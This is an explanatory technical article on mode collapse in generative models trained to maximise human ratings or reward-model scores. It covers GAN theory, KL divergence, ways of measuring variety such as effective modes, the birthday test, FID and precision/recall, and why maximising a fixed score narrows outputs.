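# Mode collapse in generators trained to maximise a learned or human score

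## Generators, scores and what each kind of training aims at

A generator is a model that turns random noise, or a prompt plus randomness, into outputs such as sounds, images or text. Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces mostly a few of the distinct kinds of output its developers meant it to cover. For example, an image model can draw nearly the same cat whatever the noise, or a chatbot can repeat the same joke whenever a user asks for one. Mode collapse occurs in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a design from 2014, and in image and language models that developers tune to raise a score of how much people like each output.

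How much variety survives training depends heavily on what the training rewards. A developer can train the generator to match some distribution, so that each kind of output appears about as often as it should, or to make every output score as high as possible. These goals have different optima, although a generator that matches a distribution of good outputs will also score well.

### The generator and the GAN objective

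A generator takes noise z, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple known distribution, and computes an output G(z). The generator's distribution, p_G, describes how often each output occurs over many draws of z. It doesn't have to be written as a formula. GANs, diffusion models and language models all have a p_G, though they produce outputs differently. In a GAN, G is a neural network that produces an output in one pass. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. A language model draws its randomness one word fragment at a time.

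Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained G alongside a second network, the discriminator D. It takes an output x and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data and not from G. The two networks push one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

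Here p_data is the distribution the training examples came from, and p_z is the distribution of the noise. Updates to D raise the sum by giving real examples high values and generated ones low values. Updates to G lower the second term, the only one G affects, by moving its outputs to where D is higher. Training alternates between the two kinds of update. Early on, D can reject the generator's poor outputs with near certainty, so the second term goes flat and gives G almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that G maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but much steeper gradients at the start.

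For any fixed generator one can work out the best possible discriminator. At a given x, D contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective, and that expression peaks at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

Suppose the real data contains two vowels, each half the time, and the generator makes the first one 90% of the time. Then D* is 0.5/1.4, about 0.36, for the first vowel and 0.5/0.6, about 0.83, for the second. The first vowel sounds right but gets the lower number because G makes it too often. G can gain by making more of the second, and the gain disappears when the split reaches 50–50 and D* equals 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in general, the game has its optimum exactly where p_G = p_data.

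The proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each generator update. Real networks meet neither condition. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that solving for the best discriminator at every update is computationally infeasible. GAN training therefore uses a discriminator that is only roughly up to date.

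### Real data and what people will accept

Matching the real data is not always the goal. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019), which replaces a GAN's discriminator with human listeners, gives an everyday example. People will accept a voice as human even when software has altered it into one that no person ever produced. A GAN that matches recordings of real speakers will not cover such voices, and more recordings would not help.

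Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023), in *HumanDiffusion*, call the wider target the human-acceptable distribution and define it as

$$p_{human}(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\int D(x)\,dx$$

In this formula, D(x) is an acceptability score, people's rating of x from 0 (unnatural) to 1 (natural), and Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. With three possible sounds rated 1, 1 and 0.5, the human-acceptable distribution gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. These shares don't depend on how common each sound is in the world. If thousands of speakers make the first sound and only a voice filter produces the second, the two still get equal shares.

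In a listening test on one Japanese vowel, Fujii and colleagues found that the human-acceptable distribution was wider than the real-data distribution. *HumanACGAN* (2021) reports the same both for naturalness and for whether a sound passed as the intended phoneme. Both teams varied only two numbers describing the sound, so their results establish that the gap exists for a small range of speech sounds but provide little evidence of its size elsewhere.

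The letter D now stands for two rather different things. A GAN's discriminator shifts whenever p_G shifts, as the two vowels showed. A listener who rates one sound at a time has no idea how many similar sounds the generator has made, and the rating stays where it was. Fujii and colleagues trained their generator to maximise the sum of these ratings over a batch of N outputs,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(G(z_n))$$

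which amounts to maximising the average of D(G(z)). They hoped to arrive at the human-acceptable distribution this way. But the objective is a sum of separate ratings, and nothing in it compares p_G with p_human. Ueda and colleagues, three of whom had worked on HumanGAN, later made that objection themselves.

Current work draws the same distinction. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) divides methods for tuning image generators into reward maximisation and distribution matching. Reward maximisation directly raises the expected score, while distribution matching aims at the starting model's distribution reweighted towards high-scoring outputs. For language models, *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, notes that training usually rewards outputs one at a time, while tasks such as producing synthetic data need control over the whole distribution of answers.

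### Where scores come from

The most direct source of a score is a person rating a single output. Fujii and colleagues had listeners mark each sound from 1 to 5, converted the marks to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averaged over listeners. Ueda and colleagues used a slider.

Many projects instead have annotators choose the better of two outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that they usually do this because comparisons are often easier and more reliable than numerical ratings. Comparisons are still opinions, so two reasonable annotators may disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward a confident but wrong answer.

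People are too slow to judge every output in a long training run, so developers usually train a model to predict their judgements. The result is a learned score, or reward model. With ratings as data, the model simply learns to predict the rating; one widely used predictor of how attractive an image is works on a scale of 1 to 10. With comparisons as data, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Each output i gets a number r_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j depends on the gap between their numbers:

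$$P(i>j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

When the two numbers are equal, the judge is equally likely to prefer either output. If i's number is higher by 1, the judge prefers i about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. To fit the numbers, developers typically take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single value, and train the whole model on recorded comparisons. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred output's number is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

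Adding the same constant to every r_i changes none of these probabilities, so a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero and need not lie between 0 and 1. For variety, a more important limit is that each comparison records only a prompt, a winner and a loser. It does not record how often either answer should appear or how many good answers the prompt has, so a reward model has little chance of learning a preference for variety from this data.

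### How a score reaches the generator

Training changes the generator's parameters, so developers need some way to turn the score of an output into a change in those parameters.

If the score is itself a neural network, training can use backpropagation, which computes how the score changes with the output and how the output changes with the generator's parameters, then multiplies the two. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) does this for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Following the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps worked less well than going back through only the last few, or even one, and the paper attributes part of the problem to gradients that explode over the full chain.

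A listener's judgement can't be differentiated, so Fujii and colleagues estimated the gradient. They added a small random nudge to a generated sound to make one version, subtracted the same nudge to make another, and asked a listener which was more natural and by how much. Weighting each nudge by the answer and averaging over several nudges approximates the direction that raises the score, which ordinary backpropagation then carries into the generator. This method needs many answers. Five nudges for each of 100 sounds over four training steps comes to 2,000 answers, even for a generator that outputs two numbers.

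Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. The generator produces a batch of outputs, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. This suits language models, whose outputs are strings of discrete words that can't be changed by small amounts. Lambert describes the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Developers also use reinforcement learning on image generators, treating each denoising step as a decision. Clark and colleagues object that this discards useful information whenever the score is differentiable, and on the 1-to-10 attractiveness score their method was more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning.

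The choice of route affects cost and speed a good deal, but the aim in each case is a higher average score.

### KL divergence, in both directions

To say how far a generator is from matching a distribution, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p be the target and q the generator's distribution over outcomes i. There are two versions, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives them their usual names:

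$$\text{forward: } KL(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad \text{reverse: } KL(q\|p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Both are zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. The forward version averages over what the target produces, the reverse version over what the generator produces, and so they put different prices on the same mistake. Take two possible outcomes, the vowels "ah" and "oh", and natural logarithms:

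| Target (ah / oh) | Generator (ah / oh) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top row, the generator rarely makes "oh", a vowel it should make half the time, and forward KL is larger than reverse KL. In the bottom row, half of the generator's output is a vowel the target hardly contains, and reverse KL is larger. If the generator in the top row never made "oh", forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only log 2, about 0.69.

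Gui, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks*, read this asymmetry as a preference for safe, repeated outputs. Reverse KL still penalises a generator that drops one of the vowels. The dropped vowel's term is zero, but the other vowel's term is 0.69, and only a 50–50 generator makes the total zero. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that under reverse KL a model "can collapse to a single mode without penalty". A generator flexible enough to represent the target has the same optimum under either direction of KL.

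The difference between forward and reverse KL matters when the generator is not flexible enough to match the target. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, considers fitting a distribution with a single peak to a target with several. Forward KL favours a broad fit that covers all the peaks and the empty space between them, while reverse KL favours a narrow fit on the largest peak. The two are therefore often called "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn that these labels do not carry over simply to training in which KL is a penalty for leaving a starting model, because the penalty also helps determine the target.

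A GAN with an optimal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric in p_data and p_G. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of the two.

Reverse KL also makes the gap between matching and maximising easy to see, because it splits into two parts:

$$KL(q\|p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] \;-\; H(q)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the generator's distribution, a measure of its spread. Huszár treats log p(x) as the quality a person perceives in x, assuming that people have an accurate sense of what occurs naturally. The listening tests count against that assumption, at least for voices, but the algebra holds for any target. Suppose the target is 60% "ah" and 40% "oh". A generator that makes only "ah" has an average log p of −0.51, and one that matches the target has −0.67, so the repetitive generator scores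 higher on log p alone. Adding entropy reverses the order, because the matching generator has an entropy of 0.67 and the repetitive one has an entropy of 0. Their reverse KL divergences are 0 and 0.51, respectively.

In its plain form, training on ratings or on a reward model maximises the average score, with no entropy term. Each output is scored on its own, so the hundredth copy scores as high as the first. For diffusion models, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) observes that maximising a reward does not specify which properties of the starting model's distribution to preserve. Variety is one of those properties. A generator trained this way might keep most of its original variety or lose nearly all of it, and the outcome could depend on the shape of the score, the starting model or how long the training runs.

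## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

To measure how much variety a generator has kept, researchers have to compare many of its outputs and decide which ones count as different. They do this in several ways, so a generator can pass one test for collapse and fail another.

### Kinds of collapse

In complete collapse, a generator gives practically the same output whatever noise it receives. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the main ways GANs fail. Complete collapse is rare in practice, and partial collapse is much more common. In partial collapse, the generator still produces several kinds of output, but rarely or never produces others that its developers intended. For example, a generator trained on handwritten digits might stop producing 4s and 7s.

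The same generator might instead produce all ten digits but write every 7 the same way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, call this intra-mode collapse, and call the loss of whole digits inter-mode collapse. They look for the same person appearing repeatedly in generated faces, because faces have no fixed list of classes.

A GAN can also cycle between modes during training. When Metz and colleagues trained one on a few clusters of points in the plane, the generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another once the discriminator had learned to reject the first. Each saved model from such a run has collapsed, but a sample pooled from several of them would look varied.

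Mode collapse differs from training collapse, in which the quality of the outputs suddenly breaks down. A generator with mode collapse can still produce excellent outputs. Training collapse happened to the large image GAN BigGAN, and language models can break down in a similar way. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and saw its accuracy on a standard test fall from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps. Its answers ran on to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

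### The effective number of modes

Training on a score is supposed to remove bad outputs, which also makes a generator less varied. A definition of collapse shouldn't count that as a loss. Yu and colleagues therefore look only at successful outputs. In their experiments the score is 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. For each problem they keep the answers that are correct and reached by valid steps, sort them by solution strategy, and work out the share q_z of each strategy z. The effective number of modes is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

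$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q_z \log q_z\Big)$$

If m strategies are equally common, this comes to m. If one strategy accounts for nearly everything, it is close to 1.

On this definition, mode collapse occurs when training concentrates the successful outputs on a substantially smaller effective number of modes than the starting model had. Yu and colleagues don't specify how large a reduction is "substantial", and they speak of partial collapse only relative to a threshold chosen in advance. In their experiments, every trained model they could measure had lost some variety but kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of its effective modes, so none had collapsed under a threshold of 80%.

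Suppose a problem has four correct solutions. Before training, a model gives ten answers equally often, the four correct ones and six wrong ones. The table shows this model and three possible results of training it.

| Model | Four right answers, share of all outputs | Wrong answers | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% / 10% / 10% / 10% | 60% | 4 |
| One answer dominates | 76.5% / 4.5% / 4.5% / 4.5% | 10% | 1.80 |
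| Only wrong answers removed | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0% | 4 |
| Every right answer kept, three barely | 97% / 1% / 1% / 1% | 0% | 1.18 |

In the second row, the model is right 90% of the time, up from 40%. Its right answers have shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, which give an entropy of 0.59. The effective number of modes is therefore exp(0.59), or about 1.80, which is 45% of its earlier value.

The model in the third row has dropped only unacceptable outputs. Its effective number stays at 4 when the entropy is calculated over successful answers, which is the sensible result. Calculating the entropy over all answers would make the effective number fall from 10 to 4, which would look like a serious loss.

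The fourth model has collapsed even though it can still produce every solution, and a sample of a thousand answers would probably include all four. Yu and colleagues intend their definition to cover such cases, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, and a definition that required a mode to vanish would hardly ever apply.

Collapse is harder to detect when a model gives a different joke for each topic but always the same joke for a given topic. Pooling its answers to 100 topics gives an effective number of 100. Yu and colleagues compute the number separately for each prompt, which gives 1, so the model has collapsed if the starting model produced several jokes per topic. If a prompt has only one good answer, the number is 1 before and after training, and the model has not collapsed on that prompt.

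The definition fits some generators less well. A GAN starts from random parameters and has no modes to lose, so it is more natural to compare its outputs with the modes in its training data. Where people rate outputs on a scale, someone has to choose the rating that counts as success. The definition also ignores variety within a mode, so a digit generator that writes every 7 identically still has ten effective modes out of ten. Yu and colleagues call this standardisation and do not treat it as collapse. Excluding it seems right for two wordings of the same proof, but less so for faces or voices, where much of the variety people care about is between members of the same class.

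### Why an average score cannot show collapse

An average score combines separate ratings, so a repeated output counts as much as a new one. Suppose listeners rate each of four sounds 0.9. The average is 0.9 whether the generator makes each sound a quarter of the time or makes only the first. If listeners instead rate the first sound 0.95, collapse onto it raises the average from 0.9125 to 0.95. More raters or a better reward model would make each rating more accurate, but the average would still not penalise repetition.

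d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found an extreme example in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026. They gave it 128 problems that each asked for a valid colouring of a small graph, and drew eight answers per problem. All 1,024 answers were correct. But when they compared two answers to the same problem, 95.1% of the pairs were the same colouring, against about 19% for a model that chose evenly among the valid ones. Accuracy alone would give this model a perfect mark. (The experiment shows concentration in a finished model, and doesn't establish which stage of training produced it.)

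Mode collapse can also develop over time without lowering accuracy. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 throughout, while the rate of repeated outputs had reached 0.60 by the third weekly check. Bajaj (2026) gives the general reason in *Evaluation Blindness*. Individual outputs are still good after mode collapse, so only measures of sets of outputs can detect it.

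### Counting modes

The most direct way to measure mode collapse is to count the modes that appear in a generator's output. If the modes are known in advance, a researcher can draw a large sample, label each output with a separately trained classifier, and count the distinct labels. Artificial data made of clusters of points doesn't require a classifier. A common rule treats a cluster as lost if no generated point falls within three standard deviations of its centre. Researchers have used such counts on grids of 25 clusters and on images that combine three digits, which gives 1,000 modes.

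Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) point out in *PacGAN* that counting modes works only for data whose modes someone has already listed, and that a count ignores imbalance, so the fourth model in the table would get a full score. Comparing each label's share of the generated samples with its share of the real data, for instance by reverse KL divergence, accounts for imbalance. It still requires a list of modes and does not measure variety within a class.

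D'Aliberti and colleagues explain a further problem with counting the different correct answers in a sample when a model is often wrong. The count also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose a model gives each of four correct answers 1% of the time. Eight draws will contain 0.31 different correct answers on average. If training turns it into the second model in the table, that average rises to 1.92, although the effective number of modes drops from 4 to 1.80.

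### The birthday paradox test

Nobody can list all possible faces. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test that needs no list, based on the fact that among 23 people two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Twenty-three people form 253 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/365. For s samples from N equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one duplicate is roughly

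$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance that a batch of s samples contains a duplicate passes one half when s is about 1.2 times the square root of N. So if about half of all batches of size s contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² different outputs.

Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. For each batch of images, a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs, and they checked those by eye. For two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. They took this to mean that each GAN could produce at most about 400² = 160,000 different faces (solving the formula exactly gives about 115,000), fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. A third GAN needed batches of about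 1,000, which suggests a million faces, five times the size of the training set but still far short of the variety in human faces.

Arora and Zhang tested a GAN one class at a time on a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Batches of 50 were enough to find duplicates among cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of about 2,500 different cars and 250,000 different ships. The training images nearest to the duplicates were quite different from them, so the generator had not simply memorised its data.

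The estimate goes wrong if some faces are much more likely than others. If a generator makes one particular face 10% of the time and otherwise draws from billions, a batch of 20 has about a 61% chance of containing that face at least twice, and the rule would then give an estimate of only about 400 different faces. Arora and Zhang reply, fairly, that such unevenness is itself a failure, but the estimate then no longer measures how many faces the generator can make. The test also relies on people to judge whether two faces are the same. Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to another type of generator because its faces were too blurred to tell. The test also doesn't show what is missing, so a generator that made a million different faces, all of them men, would do well.

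### Inception Score and FID

Two automatic measures have dominated the evaluation of image GANs. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score, which, despite its name, describes a whole set of images and is not an acceptability score. It relies on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. For each image x, the network gives probabilities over classes y, and the measure is

$$\exp\big(H(y)-\mathbb{E}_x[H(y|x)]\big)$$

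H(y|x) is the entropy of the network's class prediction for one image, which is low if the image clearly shows something. H(y) is the entropy over classes for the whole set, which is high if the classes appear equally often. A generator that makes only one image scores 1, the lowest possible value. But a generator that endlessly repeats one perfect image from each of ten classes has an H(y) of log 10 and an H(y|x) of 0, so it scores 10, the highest value that ten classes allow. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) makes the same point about a model that memorises one picture for each class of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which Inception was trained.

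The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses the same network but takes its internal features instead of its class labels. It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features for real images (r) and generated ones (g):

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) notes that a generator producing only one image per class gets a perfect Inception Score but a bad FID, because its features have too little spread. *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) checked this with datasets that contained every class but fewer and fewer distinct images. FID responded to the loss of variety. The Inception Score failed to detect it on handwritten digits and ImageNet, and responded inconsistently on two other datasets.

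FID also has limitations. It uses only the mean and covariance, which two quite different distributions can share. A generator that had memorised the whole training set would get a perfect score. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a sequel to Borji's review, warns that small samples can make FID look worse than it is.

FID's main drawback for studying collapse is that it combines quality and variety in one number. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of two generators that may have equal FIDs, although one makes sharp faces of men only and the other makes blurred faces of both sexes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) shows pairs of real models with similar FIDs (32 and 29 on digits, 65 and 62 on celebrity faces). In each pair, one model had better quality and the other had better coverage.

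### Precision and recall

That paper addresses this by reporting two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of generated outputs that fall where there is real data, and recall is roughly the share of real data that falls where the generator produces outputs. The men-only generator has high precision and low recall, while the blurred one has low precision and high recall.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) tested a refined version of precision and recall on artificial data with five real modes. When the generator covered only some of them, precision was perfect and recall equalled the fraction covered, so two modes out of five gave 0.4. Recall was perfect when the generator covered all five, but adding five spurious modes reduced precision to 0.5. Of the measures described so far, this pair shows collapse most clearly. *On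 the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) argues that researchers who judge only sample quality cannot know how much recall they gave up to get it.

In the refined version, recall depends on where generated outputs fall and hardly at all on how many fall there, so a mode can count as covered even if the generator very rarely produces it. Precision and recall, like FID, use real data as the standard. A speech generator that covered the whole human-acceptable distribution would therefore lose precision for every pleasant, natural-sounding voice it produced that no person has ever had.

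### Average pairwise distance

Another measure is the average distance between pairs of outputs, which needs neither real data nor a list of modes. Complete collapse brings it to zero, but partial collapse can raise it. Suppose outputs are points on a line from 0 to 10. A generator that spreads them evenly has an average pairwise distance of 3.3, while one that makes only 0 and 10, half the time each, has an average of 5. Broken outputs can also raise the average, because they are unlike everything else.

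The result also depends on how distance is measured. Two pictures of the same face can differ greatly in their pixels after a small change in lighting or pose, and two texts can make the same argument with few words in common. Wu and colleagues compare features from a face-recognition network and set the similarity to zero beyond a fixed distance, so that only likely repeats of the same person count. On the line from 0 to 10, this kind of measure would detect the second generator's repetition, since half of its pairs are identical.

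If the distance is 0 for two outputs in the same mode and 1 otherwise, the average distance is the chance that two outputs belong to different modes, 1 − Σq_z². d'Aliberti and colleagues compute this over correct answers to the same prompt. They also convert it into an effective number, 1/Σq_z², which gives more weight to the largest mode than the entropy version does. For the second model in the table, this number is 1.37, while the entropy version is 1.80, so an "effective number of modes" may not be on the same scale in different papers.

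### Where one mode ends and another begins

All measures that count modes depend on someone's decision about which outputs are the same. Suppose a stricter reader of the second model in the table decides that the first two solutions are one method and the last two another. The model then has two effective modes before training. Afterwards the shares are 90% and 10%, which gives 1.38 effective modes, so the model has kept 69% of its variety instead of 45%. With a threshold of 50%, it no longer counts as collapsed. If the reader treats all four solutions as one method, the model had no variety before training either. If the boundaries are very fine, every change of wording counts as a new mode, and a model that always gives the same solution can look varied.

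d'Aliberti and colleagues met this problem in their own results. One of their tasks asks for a short program that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, and each different list of divisors counts as a mode. On the harder versions of the task, a training method meant to preserve variety added 0.43 and 0.42 different correct answers per eight draws. They then repeated the analysis with paired divisors treated as the same, so that 2 and 9 were one way of dividing 18. The gains fell to 0.08 and zero. With a more neutral wording of the prompt, gains of 0.56 and 0.50 survived the same change, so the method did more than swap divisors within a pair, though under the original wording it did little else.

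## Why maximising a fixed score ends in a few outputs

To get the highest possible average on a fixed score, such as listeners' ratings or the output of an unchanging reward model, a generator must produce only the highest-scoring outputs. How it gets there, and how much variety it loses on the way, depends on the training method.

### The average score is linear

Suppose a speech generator makes three voices. Listeners rate the warm voice 0.95, the husky voice 0.90 and the tinny voice 0.60. The generator makes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, so its average score is 0.76. In general, if output i has probability p_i and score D_i, the average is

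$$\bar D=\sum_i p_i D_i$$

Each probability multiplies a fixed number, so the average is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point from the husky voice to the warm one raises the average by 0.0005, whether the generator makes the warm voice 20% of the time or 98%. Shifting probability to the warm voice therefore always raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 0.95 when the generator makes only that voice.

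This argument holds only if the scores stay the same when the probabilities change, unlike those of a GAN's discriminator. The objective must also be the plain average score, with no term for entropy or for staying close to a starting model, and the generator must be able to shift probability freely from one output to another.

Metz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single step of GAN training. While the discriminator stays fixed, the best generator puts all its probability on the output that scores highest, so they describe each generator update as a partial collapse towards that point. The discriminator's next update then lowers that output's score, whereas a panel of listeners would keep giving the warm voice 0.95.

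Maximising ratings also moves a generator away from the human-acceptable distribution. For the three voices, that distribution is 39% warm, 37% husky and 24% tinny, with an average score of 0.846. A generator that matched it could still raise its average score by making the warm voice more often.

### Ties and plateaus

If two voices both scored 0.95, moving probability between them would not change the average score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) distinguishes this kind of tie from the case where one output has the highest score. In that case, the only optimum is a generator that always produces that output. When several outputs tie for the highest score, there are infinitely many optima, and the average score can't be used to choose between them because it is the same for all.

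When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, all correct answers tie for the top score. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that every model that is always correct is then an optimum, however it divides its probability among the correct answers. Linearity therefore rules out every output below the top score, but a maths model could in principle reach 100% accuracy and keep all its correct methods. Whether it keeps them depends on the generator's limits, the path of training and chance.

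Finer scores give less protection against collapse because fewer outputs tie for the top score. In the listening tests of Fujii and colleagues, two sounds could share the top score only if every listener gave both a 5. A reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so exact ties at the top hardly ever occur.

### Limited generators

Real generators can't represent every distribution, but this doesn't prevent collapse, because fully collapsed distributions are among the easiest to represent. A network that ignores its noise input always produces the same output. To collapse, a language model only has to put high probability on one particular word fragment at each position. Reproducing a varied set of good texts in the right proportions is much harder, because the choices at different positions have to fit together.

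Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid. The starting model produces valid ones about 35% of the time. The generator chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no record of the first symbol when it chooses the last. Dymetman trained it to produce valid sequences, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. At a penalty strength of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

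The generator's limits explain only part of this. If it is always valid, each middle symbol can follow only one first symbol, so it can produce at most three different sequences and loses the other six valid ones. The further narrowing from three to one must come from the path that gradient ascent takes, because a suitable mixture of 000, 111 and 222 would be just as valid and have a smaller penalty. Dymetman saw similar collapse under a weak penalty even with a generator that could remember the first symbol. Starting instead from a solution found under a stronger penalty reduced the collapse substantially.

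### Noisy ratings

People sometimes reject good outputs and accept bad ones. If each rating contains a fresh random error, the errors average out over many ratings, and training maximises the expected score. Suppose a rater accepts good outputs 80% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. Good outputs still have the higher expected score, 0.8 against 0.3, but the gap is half what a perfect rater would give.

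Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied rating errors in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each output with others for the same prompt. According to their analysis, noise mainly changes the speed of learning as long as the rater accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. If the rater accepts both equally often, training does not systematically shift towards either, and if it accepts bad outputs more often, they take over. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python code and corrupted its marks by varying amounts. As predicted, its accuracy rose when the marks still favoured good code and fell when they favoured bad code.

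This kind of noise doesn't protect variety, because the same outputs still score best. A reward model's errors can reduce variety further, because they are the same every time the model scores a given output. Suppose people would rate 100 answers equally, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring answer will score about 0.05 above the average, and maximising the learned score then favours that answer alone.

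### The path under natural-gradient flow

The optimum doesn't show what a generator looks like before training is complete. To work that out, suppose the generator stores one number z_i for each output and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A natural-gradient method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the generator's distribution, and not by how much it changes the stored numbers. *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, a paper on learning in games, derives the resulting update. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) adds to each z_i an amount proportional to how far output i's score lies above the average. With very small steps, the probabilities follow

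$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(D_i-\bar D)$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. As Rad and colleagues explain, types with above-average fitness become more common and the others become rarer. Here t is training time, in units that include the learning rate.

Dividing both sides by p_i gives the growth rate of log p_i, which is D_i − D̄. The average D̄ is the same for every output, so it cancels when two outputs are compared:

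$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=D_i-D_j$$

The right-hand side is constant, so the log-ratio changes in a straight line. Adding up the change from time 0 to time t gives

$$p_t(i)=\frac{p_0(i)\,e^{tD_i}}{\sum_j p_0(j)\,e^{tD_j}}$$

This formula gives the following path for the three voices. The last column counts only voices rated at least 0.8, following the definition of mode collapse that considers only successful outputs.

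| Time t | Warm | Husky | Tinny | Average score | Effective modes, all voices | Effective modes, warm and husky only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.7600 | 2.80 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 50.4% | 45.8% | 3.8% | 0.9138 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.9445 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.9495 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Up to t = 10, training does what its developers would want. The average score rises by 0.154, and only the tinny voice becomes rare. The warm and husky voices are slightly better balanced than at the start. Between t = 10 and t = 100, the average rises by only 0.036, and the husky voice nearly disappears. Almost all the loss of acceptable variety therefore happens while the score improves very little.

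The improvement slows because the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores among current outputs. That variance is 0.026 at the start and about 0.000025 at t = 100, when nearly every output is the same voice. A developer watching the average score would see it level off while the husky voice was still losing most of its share of the outputs.

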